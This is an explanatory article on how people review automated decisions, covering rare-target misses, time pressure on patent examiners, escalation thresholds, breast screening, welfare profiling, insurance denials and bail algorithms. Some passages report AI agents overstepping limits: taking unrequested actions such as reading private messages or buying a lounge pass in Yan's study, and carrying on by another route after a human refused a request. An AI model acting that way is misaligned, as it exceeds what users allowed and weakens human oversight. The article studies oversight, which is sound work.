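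The true shift may be smaller than reported. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough data to include. The effect was also stronger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right. Most working reviewers never get feedback that quickly, so Caruso and colleagues warn that the problem may look worse in the laboratory than it is in practice.

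A radiologist who studies every image but reports only clear tumours is demanding more evidence, not approving by default, although the result is the same for a patient whose cancer is missed. According to a leading theory of the effect, people also stop searching sooner when targets are rare, and *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that their attention drifts from the task. Both behaviours are closer to default approval.

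People also seem to miss rare kinds of target even when they often see other kinds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of the 30 that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If payments work the same way, a checker who regularly refuses entries for wrong amounts may still miss a forged loan guarantee because she has never seen one.

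The effect is hard to reduce. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven methods, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that raised detection was inserting bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback, and it also produced more false alarms. The failure of paired searching is discouraging for dual authorisation, although the pairs worked together rather than checking independently.

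### When bad cases are common

Approving an agent's action differs from searching an image, so a study of approvals in which bad actions were common is useful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions, more than four times the detection rate of Anthropic's testers.

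The high base rate may be part of the reason, but much else differed. Yan described each action in plain language instead of showing a command. Participants had just answered questions about what an agent should be allowed to do, and they had only 18 decisions to make. The bad actions were also milder, and people approved the mildest most often. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport, while seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

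Another group in Yan's study provides a better test. For these 44 people, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions and escalated the other ten, including all seven bad ones. Seeing fewer prompts, 70% of them for bad actions, should have made people more suspicious. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight in the first group, but blocked a slightly smaller share of the bad actions (53.9%). Perhaps they didn't notice how many of the prompts were for bad actions, because the session was short and they saw no results.

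A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. For each rule, they could always allow the action, never allow it, or have the agent ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the bad actions the agent asked about. Overall, 60% of the bad actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who decided on each action individually. Having set rules may have made people feel protected, but the cause is uncertain because the groups were small and Yan assigned some late recruits only to the group with rules.

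Cutting the number of prompts therefore doesn't necessarily improve review. In a session of 18 decisions, people had little time to get tired, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit over a long working day.

### Less time to find a reason

The strongest evidence about review time comes from the US Patent Office, which gives examiners fewer hours per application after each promotion. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, examiners get 45.1 hours in the lowest grade studied and 23.4 in the highest. In compound tools, one of the simplest, they get 19.7 hours in the lowest grade and 10.2 in the highest.

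In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used data on 1.4 million applications to follow individual patent examiners through promotions that reduced their time per application. As an examiner's time per application roughly halved, the share of applications she granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. They estimate that the patent office's overall grant rate, about 68%, would fall by about 14 points if every examiner had as much time as those in the lowest grade they studied.

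Lenient examiners might be more likely to win promotion, so following the same people is much better than comparing busy reviewers with others. Supervisors also assigned applications roughly at random within each technical group, so senior examiners weren't getting better inventions. Promotions to the two highest levels reduced supervision as well as review time, and the reduced supervision could have made examiners more lenient. But grant rates also rose after lower promotions that left supervision unchanged.

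With less time, examiners also did less of their own searching for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. Owners were less likely to renew the additional patents, and later inventors cited them less often, so many were probably of lower quality. But renewals and citations measure value better than they measure legal validity, and some of the additional patents may have been correctly granted.

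After adjusting for grade, examiners' grant rates rose by about eight points in the first few years and then declined, returning to their starting level after 14 years. Examiners who reached the top grade became more lenient at once and then gradually stricter. Neither pattern fits simple complacency with age, which should have raised grant rates steadily between promotions.

These examiners still had hours for each application, far longer than a nurse has to check a dose or a developer to check a command. Time that is generous for one task can be too short for another, because tasks differ in how long it takes to find a reason to refuse.

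### The work of saying no

Patent law makes refusing an application harder than approving it. The office must presume that an application is valid, so an examiner must grant the patent unless she sets out a reason for rejecting it. If she runs out of time before she can do so, she approves by default. If she instead had to prove that the invention was new before granting a patent, the same shortage of time would probably produce more refusals.

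Few organisations have a formal rule like this, but many have an informal version. A bank's checker can release a payment with a click, but to refuse it must explain the problem to the maker and perhaps delay a customer. Refusing an AI agent can be even less rewarding. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, saw the agent continue by another route, and could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. Someone who expects this has less reason to refuse the next request.

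In hospitals, Kwan and colleagues found better results from systems that made doctors record a reason for rejecting the computer's advice. That requirement helps when the advice is usually right. But if a company makes reviewers justify every reversal of an automated decision and not every approval, the extra effort will make them more likely to approve the machine's mistakes.

The effect of blame is harder to establish. Zhao and colleagues reported that junior nurses are reluctant to challenge senior colleagues. A checker who holds up a sound payment may be blamed for the delay, but a reviewer may also be blamed for approving a bad case, which should make her more careful. Neither Anthropic nor Yan varied the consequences of refusing, and the patent data don't show whether fear of complaints or lack of time was responsible.

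Some people examine flawed work and still approve it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible sign. Those who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted what they saw. More time or fewer prompts might not have helped them, because they needed to know what to test.

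### Why there is no fixed number of cases

A reviewer has to spend effort on every case to stop an occasional bad one. Suppose one case in 1,000 is bad, and a two-minute examination would reveal the problem half the time. Stopping one bad case then takes an average of 2,000 examinations, or about 67 hours. If one case in ten is bad, it takes 40 minutes. If the rate is one in 1,000 but the screen shows so little that an examination reveals only one problem in 20, it takes about 667 hours.

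For the organisation, 67 hours of work may be worth spending if the bad case is a $10 million payment, but the reviewer doesn't lose the $10 million. Checking takes her time, puts her behind on other work and may annoy colleagues. If a bad case gets through, others may share the blame or nobody may trace it to her. Anthropic's testers had even less reason to look, since a dangerous command could not hurt them. A conscientious person will often examine cases anyway, but few people can do so all day when their experience and incentives both discourage it.

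No study gives a number of cases or minutes after which people approve by default, and it would differ between jobs. Responses to the clinical trial alerts declined over months, patent examiners became more lenient as soon as they had less time, and most of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command even near the start. The evidence that shortage of time and rarity of bad cases lead to default approval is the strongest, and the evidence for frequent, repetitive alerts is reasonably good. There is weaker evidence that reviewers approve by default because they gradually tire within a session, which is what people usually mean by approval fatigue. A company that gives its reviewers more breaks may therefore see little improvement if they still have ten seconds for each case and almost never find anything wrong.

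## What happens when people are sent mostly borderline cases?

An escalation threshold determines how many cases reviewers see and how difficult those cases are. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, give an example from wildlife conservation. Motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti produce far more pictures than rangers can look through, and about seven in ten are empty because wind or heat set off the camera. Software scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain an animal. It files low-scoring pictures as empty and high-scoring ones as containing an animal. It escalates pictures that score between two thresholds to a person, which researchers in this field call deferring.

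Bondi and colleagues placed the band using pictures that volunteers had already labelled. They tried many pairs of thresholds to find the one that made the software and the volunteers most accurate together, with a limit on how many pictures people would have to see. They settled on escalating about 1%. The software was right on 97.8% of the pictures it kept but only 57.7% of those it escalated, so its score was good at identifying pictures it was likely to get wrong. The researchers estimated that people would need at most three hours a month to check the escalated pictures, compared with about 300 hours for all of them.

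### What changes when the band widens

Widening the band always sends reviewers more cases, but not always harder ones. In the Serengeti example, the most doubtful pictures are in the middle of the band, so widening it adds pictures that are easier, on average, than the ones people were already reviewing. By contrast, if a bank escalates only payments with a fraud score above 95 out of 100, most of those payments may be blatant frauds. If it lowers the threshold to 60, its reviewers will also get payments that look odd but may have an innocent explanation, which are harder to judge. Reviewers' work can also get harder without growing if software takes over the easy cases they used to decide.

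Lowering a threshold usually also reduces the base rate among flagged cases. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) used a million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. When the threshold flagged 5% of the honest applications, about 11% of all flagged applications were fraudulent. When it was lowered to flag 15% of the honest ones, that share fell to about 6%. Reviewers would have had three times as many false alarms to read, and people tend to miss a larger share of bad cases when those cases are rare.

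Reviewers also agree less about borderline cases. Suppose each reviewer decides 84% of ordinary cases and 60% of borderline ones correctly, and that they make their mistakes independently. Two reviewers would then agree on 73% of the ordinary cases but only 52% of the borderline ones, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. Dual authorisation would delay nearly half of the borderline cases, and when the reviewers agreed on one, they would be wrong about 31% of the time.

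Reviewers can also get less feedback, because the more doubtful payments they refuse, the less they can learn about whether they were right. If a reviewer approves a fraudulent payment, the victim will probably complain, but if the reviewer refuses a payment, the bank may never learn whether it was fraudulent. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, avoids this problem by recording whether each payment is fraudulent, including the blocked ones, which a real bank can't do.

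### More cases or harder cases

Three reviewers who each work seven hours a day have 1,260 minutes between them. That gives them 6.3 minutes per case at 200 cases a day, and less than 1.6 minutes at 800. Suppose an ordinary case takes five minutes to examine properly and a borderline one takes 15.

| | Cases a day | Minutes needed for each | Minutes available for each | Cases the team can examine properly |
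|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 5 | 6.3 | 200 |
| Volume rises | 800 | 5 | 1.6 | 252 |
| Difficulty rises | 200 | 15 | 6.3 | 84 |

A manager might notice the rise in volume at once because the queue is four times as long, but the rise in difficulty is easier to miss. The team still receives 200 cases and can clear them all by the end of the day if reviewers spend no more than 6.3 minutes on each case that needs 15 minutes.

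If volume is the problem, the organisation can hire more reviewers (ten could handle the 800 cases) or send them fewer cases. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends capping each reviewer's load over a given period, with different limits for different levels of risk. If the load exceeds the limit, the report recommends slowing the system down, pausing low-priority AI agents or adding reviewers. This is sensible because reviewers would otherwise have to read faster to keep up.

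Extra staff or time will help with difficult cases only if there is more information to find. If nothing in the file shows whether a payment is genuine, the reviewer has to be able to phone the customer. If reviewers disagree because the organisation has never decided how much risk it will accept, hiring more of them won't resolve the disagreement, and somebody senior has to set the policy.

Sending reviewers fewer cases can make the average case harder. If a company shortens the queue by narrowing the range of scores sent for review to the most doubtful ones, it removes the easier cases. Halving the number of cases then saves less than half of the work, so a manager who also halves the team will leave the remaining reviewers with too little time.

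### Choosing between the machine and a person

The simplest way to choose cases for escalation is to send people the ones the software is least sure about. But a person may be no better at those, so researchers developed learning to defer, which studies how a system can learn which cases to hand over. A learning-to-defer system estimates two probabilities for each case: that the machine would be right and that the person would be. In the basic version, it escalates the case if

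P(person is right) > P(machine is right)

If the machine has a 70% chance of being right about a loan application and the reviewer has an 80% chance, the system escalates the application. If the reviewer's chance is only 65%, the machine decides, even though it has a 30% chance of being wrong.

The system usually learns how likely the reviewer is to be right from her past decisions, and most methods assume that this probability stays fixed. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) object in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* that people get better as they warm up and worse as they tire. If the reviewer's chance of being right about the loan falls from 80% to 60% during the afternoon, a system that still assumes 80% will keep sending her applications that the machine would decide better.

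Zhang and colleagues' system, FALCON, counts the cases it has sent to the person and considers that count before sending another. They tested it on sets of images with simulated people whose accuracy varied with the number of images they had been sent. On one set, with 200 images per session, a simulated person started at 70–90% accuracy and peaked at 80–100% after at most 20 escalated images. Accuracy then fell towards 40–50%, and was halfway down after 50 to 100 escalated images. The software was right about 65% of the time throughout, so it made sense to use the person early and sparingly.

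FALCON was more accurate than four earlier methods, whatever share of the images it escalated. But the people were simulated, and they tired in the way the system was built to handle. FALCON also did best in a test where the person's accuracy stayed above 80%, so something other than its allowance for fatigue may explain part of the advantage. The results show that a system can make good use of a fatigue curve if it has one, but they don't establish what that curve is for real reviewers.

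DeCCaF, a system developed by Alves and colleagues, addresses limited capacity instead. If one fraud analyst is better than the software and all her colleagues, an ordinary learning-to-defer system would send her every case. DeCCaF limits how many cases each analyst can receive in a given period, such as a day, and tries to minimise the cost of mistakes within those limits. The period matters because an analyst who can handle 2,000 cases in a month can't handle them all in one day.

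DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. The nine analysts in each test were simulated, and their accuracy didn't depend on how many cases they had already seen. DeCCaF therefore keeps within a limit on the number of cases but doesn't account for people becoming less accurate as they approach it.

Alves and colleagues also warn against the common shortcut of training the software only for the cases it will keep. This can improve results while the reviewers are available. But if several reviewers are ill, the software has to decide cases it was never trained to handle. An organisation that relies on escalation should know what will happen to doubtful cases when reviewers are absent.

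*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset with 50 simulated analysts because no public dataset existed for studying deferral in fraud detection. Simulated analysts are useful for comparing ways of assigning cases, but they can't be used to measure how accurate real analysts are on the cases that are hardest for software.

### When reviewing less is safer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to argue that escalating every action of an AI agent can be less safe than escalating only some. Turan wrote a list of 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. The 83 actions in the last two groups counted as dangerous.

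Software gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions below the threshold went ahead automatically, and the others went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, was

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *ℓ* is the number of actions the reviewer has handled so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first 25. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further action until it reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th, and it stays there.

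A dangerous action can get through because the software allows it or because a tired reviewer approves it. With a lower escalation threshold, the software allows fewer dangerous actions but the reviewer approves more of them. Turan tested different thresholds to find the one that let the fewest dangerous actions through overall.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the software escalated everything |
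|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If Turan had assumed a perfect reviewer, the best policy would have been to escalate almost everything, because the software was poor at telling these actions apart and Turan weighted a missed danger much more heavily than a false alarm. With a reviewer whose capacity was 25, escalating everything let 57% of the dangerous actions through. Escalating 64% of the actions reduced this to 42%, which is still a very poor result for a safety check.

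Increasing the reviewer's capacity helped more than choosing the best threshold. At a capacity of 25, the best threshold lowered the share of dangerous actions that got through by 15 percentage points. Doubling the capacity lowered it by another 20 points.

Turan acknowledges that the fatigue curve is an assumption, not something measured in real people. The result follows almost directly from the formula for that curve. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the list and one reviewer with a capacity of 25 sees all 125, the formula gives an average miss rate of 52%, close to Turan's 57%. If two such reviewers each take half of the list, the rate falls to about 23%. So the simulation is a good argument against giving one person a very long queue, but a weaker one against reviewing every action if the organisation can afford enough reviewers.

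The curve also assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes at first. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command even early in the session, so accuracy was already much lower before it declined among those who had answered many prompts. A real reviewer might therefore miss more than the simulated one at first, but get worse by a smaller amount afterwards.

Turan also measured how much three language-model reviewers disagreed about which actions were risky. One was told to be cautious, another to be pragmatic and the third to follow compliance rules strictly. Their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.52). The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled only 45 safe. This shows that different attitudes to risk can produce very different answers on hard cases, but it doesn't show how much a company's own staff would disagree.

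### What people do with the cases a machine gives up

Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 of the Serengeti pictures that the software had escalated. The participants didn't know that the software had escalated all of them. For a quarter of the pictures, they saw no message about the software, and for another quarter, they saw only a message that it had deferred. For the rest, they saw the software's prediction, either alone or with the deferral message. The researchers chose the pictures so that the software's predictions were correct for half of them.

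With no message, people judged 58.4% of the pictures correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the data used to place the band, which also included easy pictures, individual volunteers had judged 96% correctly. Using 96% as the reviewers' accuracy would greatly overestimate what escalation could achieve.

Accuracy rose to 61.9% when people learned only that the software had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants took the deferral as a sign that the picture was difficult and looked harder, though the experiment didn't record how long they looked. The improvement is modest, but telling people about a deferral takes almost no effort.

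Showing people the software's prediction made them less accurate on average. When the prediction was right, people shown only the prediction did about five percentage points better than people shown no message. When it was wrong, they did nearly nine points worse and were right only 41.9% of the time. The harm was larger than the benefit because people already tended to agree with the software when it was right, which left less room for improvement. People were also more easily swayed when they were unsure. Seeing the machine's answer first therefore primes a reviewer, and on borderline cases she has little confidence in her own judgement to help her resist it.

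A more basic problem is that people tended to struggle with the same pictures that the software got wrong. Without seeing its predictions, they correctly judged about 66% of the pictures it got right but only about 50% of those it got wrong, which is roughly what they would have scored by guessing.

The software was right on 57.7% of all the escalated pictures. If people's results held for that mix, they would have been right on about 60%, so using their answers instead would have raised accuracy by about two percentage points on 1% of the pictures. This calculation is rough because the researchers also balanced the types of mistake, but it suggests that finding the cases a machine is bad at is much easier than finding people who are better at them.

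The participants were amateurs looking at distant animals, and Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same results in every task. Two experts on the Serengeti pictures also did better when they learned that the software had deferred, although their results differed in other respects. In a medical pilot described in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024), people did better on escalated cases when a language model gave them guidance. They tended to reach the right answer after a disagreement even when the model was wrong. So showing people a machine's advice on hard cases isn't always harmful, but an organisation should test it with its own reviewers first.

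Escalation may also give reviewers long runs of the same kind of case. In *Too Much of the Same*, a later study of this effect, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first tested three methods of choosing cases to escalate. Software's predictions tend to be less certain for types of case that were rare in its training data, so it escalates those types more often. On chest X-rays, where only about 3% of the training images belonged to the rarer class, the methods escalated 10% of all images but 38–48% of those in that class. In a set of tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, one class made up about half of the escalated tweets at first, and about 90% after the researchers removed most of its training examples.

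They then asked 226 people to classify 150 escalated pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, without telling them whether their answers were right. Smooth galaxies made up 10% of the pictures for one group, 50% for another and 90% for the third. People correctly identified 79% of the smooth galaxies when these were rare, 72% when they were half of the pictures and 62% when they were most of them. People were also better at identifying galaxies that weren't smooth when those were rarer.

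This is the opposite of what happened in the X-ray and baggage experiments, where people missed the rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues think participants expected a mixture and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the two unbalanced groups, people who changed their answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the main result, so it needs another test. The lack of feedback may also matter, because participants could not find out that nearly all the galaxies were of one kind.

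If fraud reviewers behave like this, a reviewer whose escalated payments are nearly all sound might start refusing some because approving everything feels careless. Telling reviewers roughly what share of escalated cases is bad could help, and Pesenti and colleagues suggest something similar. But a reviewer who knows that 95% of cases are sound may stop looking for the other 5%.

Participants' accuracy didn't fall over the 150 pictures. People may still tire in longer or more demanding work, but this result suggests that FALCON's tests may overstate fatigue. In those tests, simulated people's accuracy had fallen halfway from its best to its worst level after 50 to 100 images. Receiving only hard cases may even suit some people. In an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues that Pesenti and colleagues summarise, people felt more capable and more satisfied when working on escalated cases than on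 a random selection.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence for sorting cases by machine comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in southwest Sweden. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, software scored each woman's examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software's makers had designed it to give about a tenth of examinations a 10.

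*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) compared about 53,000 women screened this way with about 53,000 whose examinations had the usual two readings. Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group (61,248 compared with 109,692) but found 338 cancers there compared with 262 in the other group, or 29% more per woman screened. The rate of false positives, meaning women called back who turned out not to have cancer, was practically the same.

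Finding more cancers at screening isn't necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial didn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, but it met its aim of showing that AI didn't increase them by more than 20%. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result.

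The screening programme cut its readings by nearly half without missing more cancers, and it probably missed fewer. This is strong evidence that more human review isn't always better. But several features of the trial made the radiologists' task easier than it would have been if they had reviewed only borderline cases and nobody had checked the rest.

A radiologist read every examination. The software's score determined only whether a second radiologist would read it too, so a cancer in a low-scoring examination could still be found. The radiologists also kept seeing ordinary examinations, which may have helped them judge the doubtful ones.

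Two people read the examinations that were most likely to show cancer. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, the version of the software used in the trial gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If a tenth of the examinations get that score, these cancers are almost nine times as common among them as among all the women screened. By contrast, the bank that lowers its threshold gives its reviewers more false alarms.

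The software's marks on suspicious areas were hidden at first, and the radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of the reading, when they could check for anything they had overlooked. They could see the risk score throughout, so the check wasn't fully independent. The arrangement resembles the most successful message in Bondi and colleagues' experiment, where people knew that a picture needed care but had to examine it without the software's answer.

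Radiologists could also refer cases they couldn't settle to a meeting where two radiologists looked at the examination again and decided together. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, they were told to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false positive, which made dismissing the warning harder than following it. They were also experienced. Eleven of the 16 read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and all but two had more than five years' practice.

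The trial tested these features together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The marks on the images, rather than the sorting, may explain some or all of the extra cancers detected. The radiologists also knew which group each examination belonged to. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* adds that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and didn't assess cost-effectiveness. A clinic with less experienced radiologists might not get the same results.

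The MASAI results don't support letting the software clear low-scoring examinations without any human reading, because a radiologist read all of those examinations in the trial. The change would save most of the remaining work, but in the Norwegian study, 55% of the interval cancers had scored below 10. A programme that relied on the score alone would have cleared those examinations without a radiologist checking them.

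## Do people correct automated decisions about other people?

A cancer that radiologists miss often shows up later, so researchers in the Swedish trial could count the radiologists' mistakes. If a clerk accepts a computer's wrong decision about an unemployed man, or a judge detains a defendant who would have caused no trouble, the mistake may never come to light. Researchers can still count how often officials reverse the computer, but it is much harder to find out whether the reversals improve decisions, and a high count doesn't mean that they do.

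### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. *E-government in the welfare state* (2016), a chapter by the Polish digital rights organisation Panoptykon Foundation, describes how a clerk interviewed each person at a computer and the software scored each of 24 characteristics, such as age, education and disability, from 0 to 8. The possible causes of unemployment did not include homelessness or time in prison.

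A person's group made a large difference to the help they could get. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, about two-thirds of people were in the second group, which received most of the resources. About 30% were in the third, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. They were also eligible for help in theory, but Panoptykon Foundation found that 38% of job centres had no programme for them. A clerk who thought the software had wrongly put someone in the third group therefore had a good reason to object.

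Clerks could refuse the computer's choice only in exceptional circumstances. Early statistics showed that they changed just under one result in 100. AlgorithmWatch attributes the low rate mostly to a lack of time, but clerks also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

Accurate software is a poor explanation for why clerks made so few changes. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data about unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model. The designers had also fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analysis. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres said the profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded it should change.

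The 1% figure also leaves out some of what clerks did. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who disliked the algorithm rarely contradicted it. Some worked around the system without openly correcting it. They could do this easily when interviewing unemployed people, because they had to match each person's account of what kept them out of work with one of 22 options. Choosing another option could change the score without recording a reversal. This may have helped some people, but it also made the clerks appear to agree with the computer more often than they did.

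Automation bias alone therefore does not explain the low rate. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) identifies influences from policy, the organisation, professional practice and the technology. Training clerks to be more sceptical would address only some of these, and many of the clerks were sceptical already.

Their power to change results had little to do with why the system ended. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified the data in law instead of leaving this to the government, and the government then decided to scrap the system.

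### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, signed off denials even faster than Polish clerks accepted categories. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had used a system called PXDX to refuse payment on 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. This is a reasonable defence of the automatic approvals, since a doctor would add little to them, but a weaker defence of the denials. Nobody could find out in 1.2 seconds whether a claim without the expected code was for an unnecessary test, or whether the patient's doctor had entered the wrong code or had an unusual reason for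 the test.

Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, their complaint alleged that Cigna broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. These allegations, made at the start of the lawsuit, did not establish how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

Appeals are a poor guide to how many denials are wrong. PBS News Hour reported that American health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed only about 0.2% of them, or roughly 100,000. In a letter to Cigna, members of Congress cited a group of refusals to approve procedures in advance, about 80% of which ended in the patient's favour. They argued that similar rates in Cigna's commercial plans would mean that customers were paying for care their insurance should have covered.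 But people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of wrong denials among people who never appealed could be much lower than 80%. Even a much lower share could matter a great deal, because millions of denials are never appealed.

### Bail judges and an algorithm

Judges deciding on bail reverse a computer's recommendations much more often than the Polish clerks did. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. Software scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges reversed 18% of its recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

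To judge these reversals, the researchers needed to know how defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody can observe for those who stayed in jail. They could estimate this because the court assigned defendants to judges almost at random within a given shift, so the judges received similar mixes of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the behaviour of the people they released gives a good estimate of how all defendants below that score would have behaved. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

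They repeated this for different risk scores to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm alone had released any given share of defendants. They then calculated, for each judge:

misconduct among the people the judge released − misconduct if the algorithm had released the same share

At a release rate of just over 80%, an estimated 13.8% of the people the algorithm released would miss court or be arrested again. If a judge released the same share and the figure was 16%, the judge did 2.2 percentage points worse. Comparing them at the same release rate matters because a judge who releases more people than the algorithm may be more lenient but no worse at predicting who is risky.

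Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6.1 percentage points). On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, but this figure is much less certain (standard error 14.1 percentage points).

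Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, but the researchers estimated that only 14.7% would have done so if everybody had been released. If both figures are right, the defendants the judges jailed were less risky on average than those they released. However, the estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the true rate could easily be above 15.9%. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is firmer, because it held when the researchers used other estimation methods and when they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests.

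These judges had little chance to learn anything the algorithm had missed. They generally decided before the hearing, from a written report. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant no questions. Judges who spend half an hour with a defendant might do better, but the study can't show whether they would.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues compared a group of better judges with the rest and found that the better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for similar defendants. Experience, sex, race and political party made no significant difference to which group a judge was in, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

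The better judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which somebody had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

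This evidence is only suggestive, partly because the better group probably contained some judges who did worse than the algorithm. It included every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse was below 90%. The estimates for individual judges were also too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. Banning reversals would probably reduce misconduct overall, but it would also prevent useful reversals, and a court couldn't easily keep those by letting only the best judges disagree with the algorithm.

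### Child-welfare screeners and faulty scores

People may be more useful when the software is faulty. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scored each report from 1 to 20, using records about the family. The software flagged the reports with the highest predicted risk that a child would have to leave home. A worker who didn't want to investigate a flagged report needed a supervisor's approval.

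The county later found that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the software had shown workers some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Most of the scores workers saw had been right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to test whether workers followed wrong scores as readily as correct ones.

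Workers deciding whether to investigate reports about families investigated 66% of all the reports the software flagged, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. When a family's correct score would have triggered a flag, workers were about as likely to investigate when the displayed score was very low as when it was higher.

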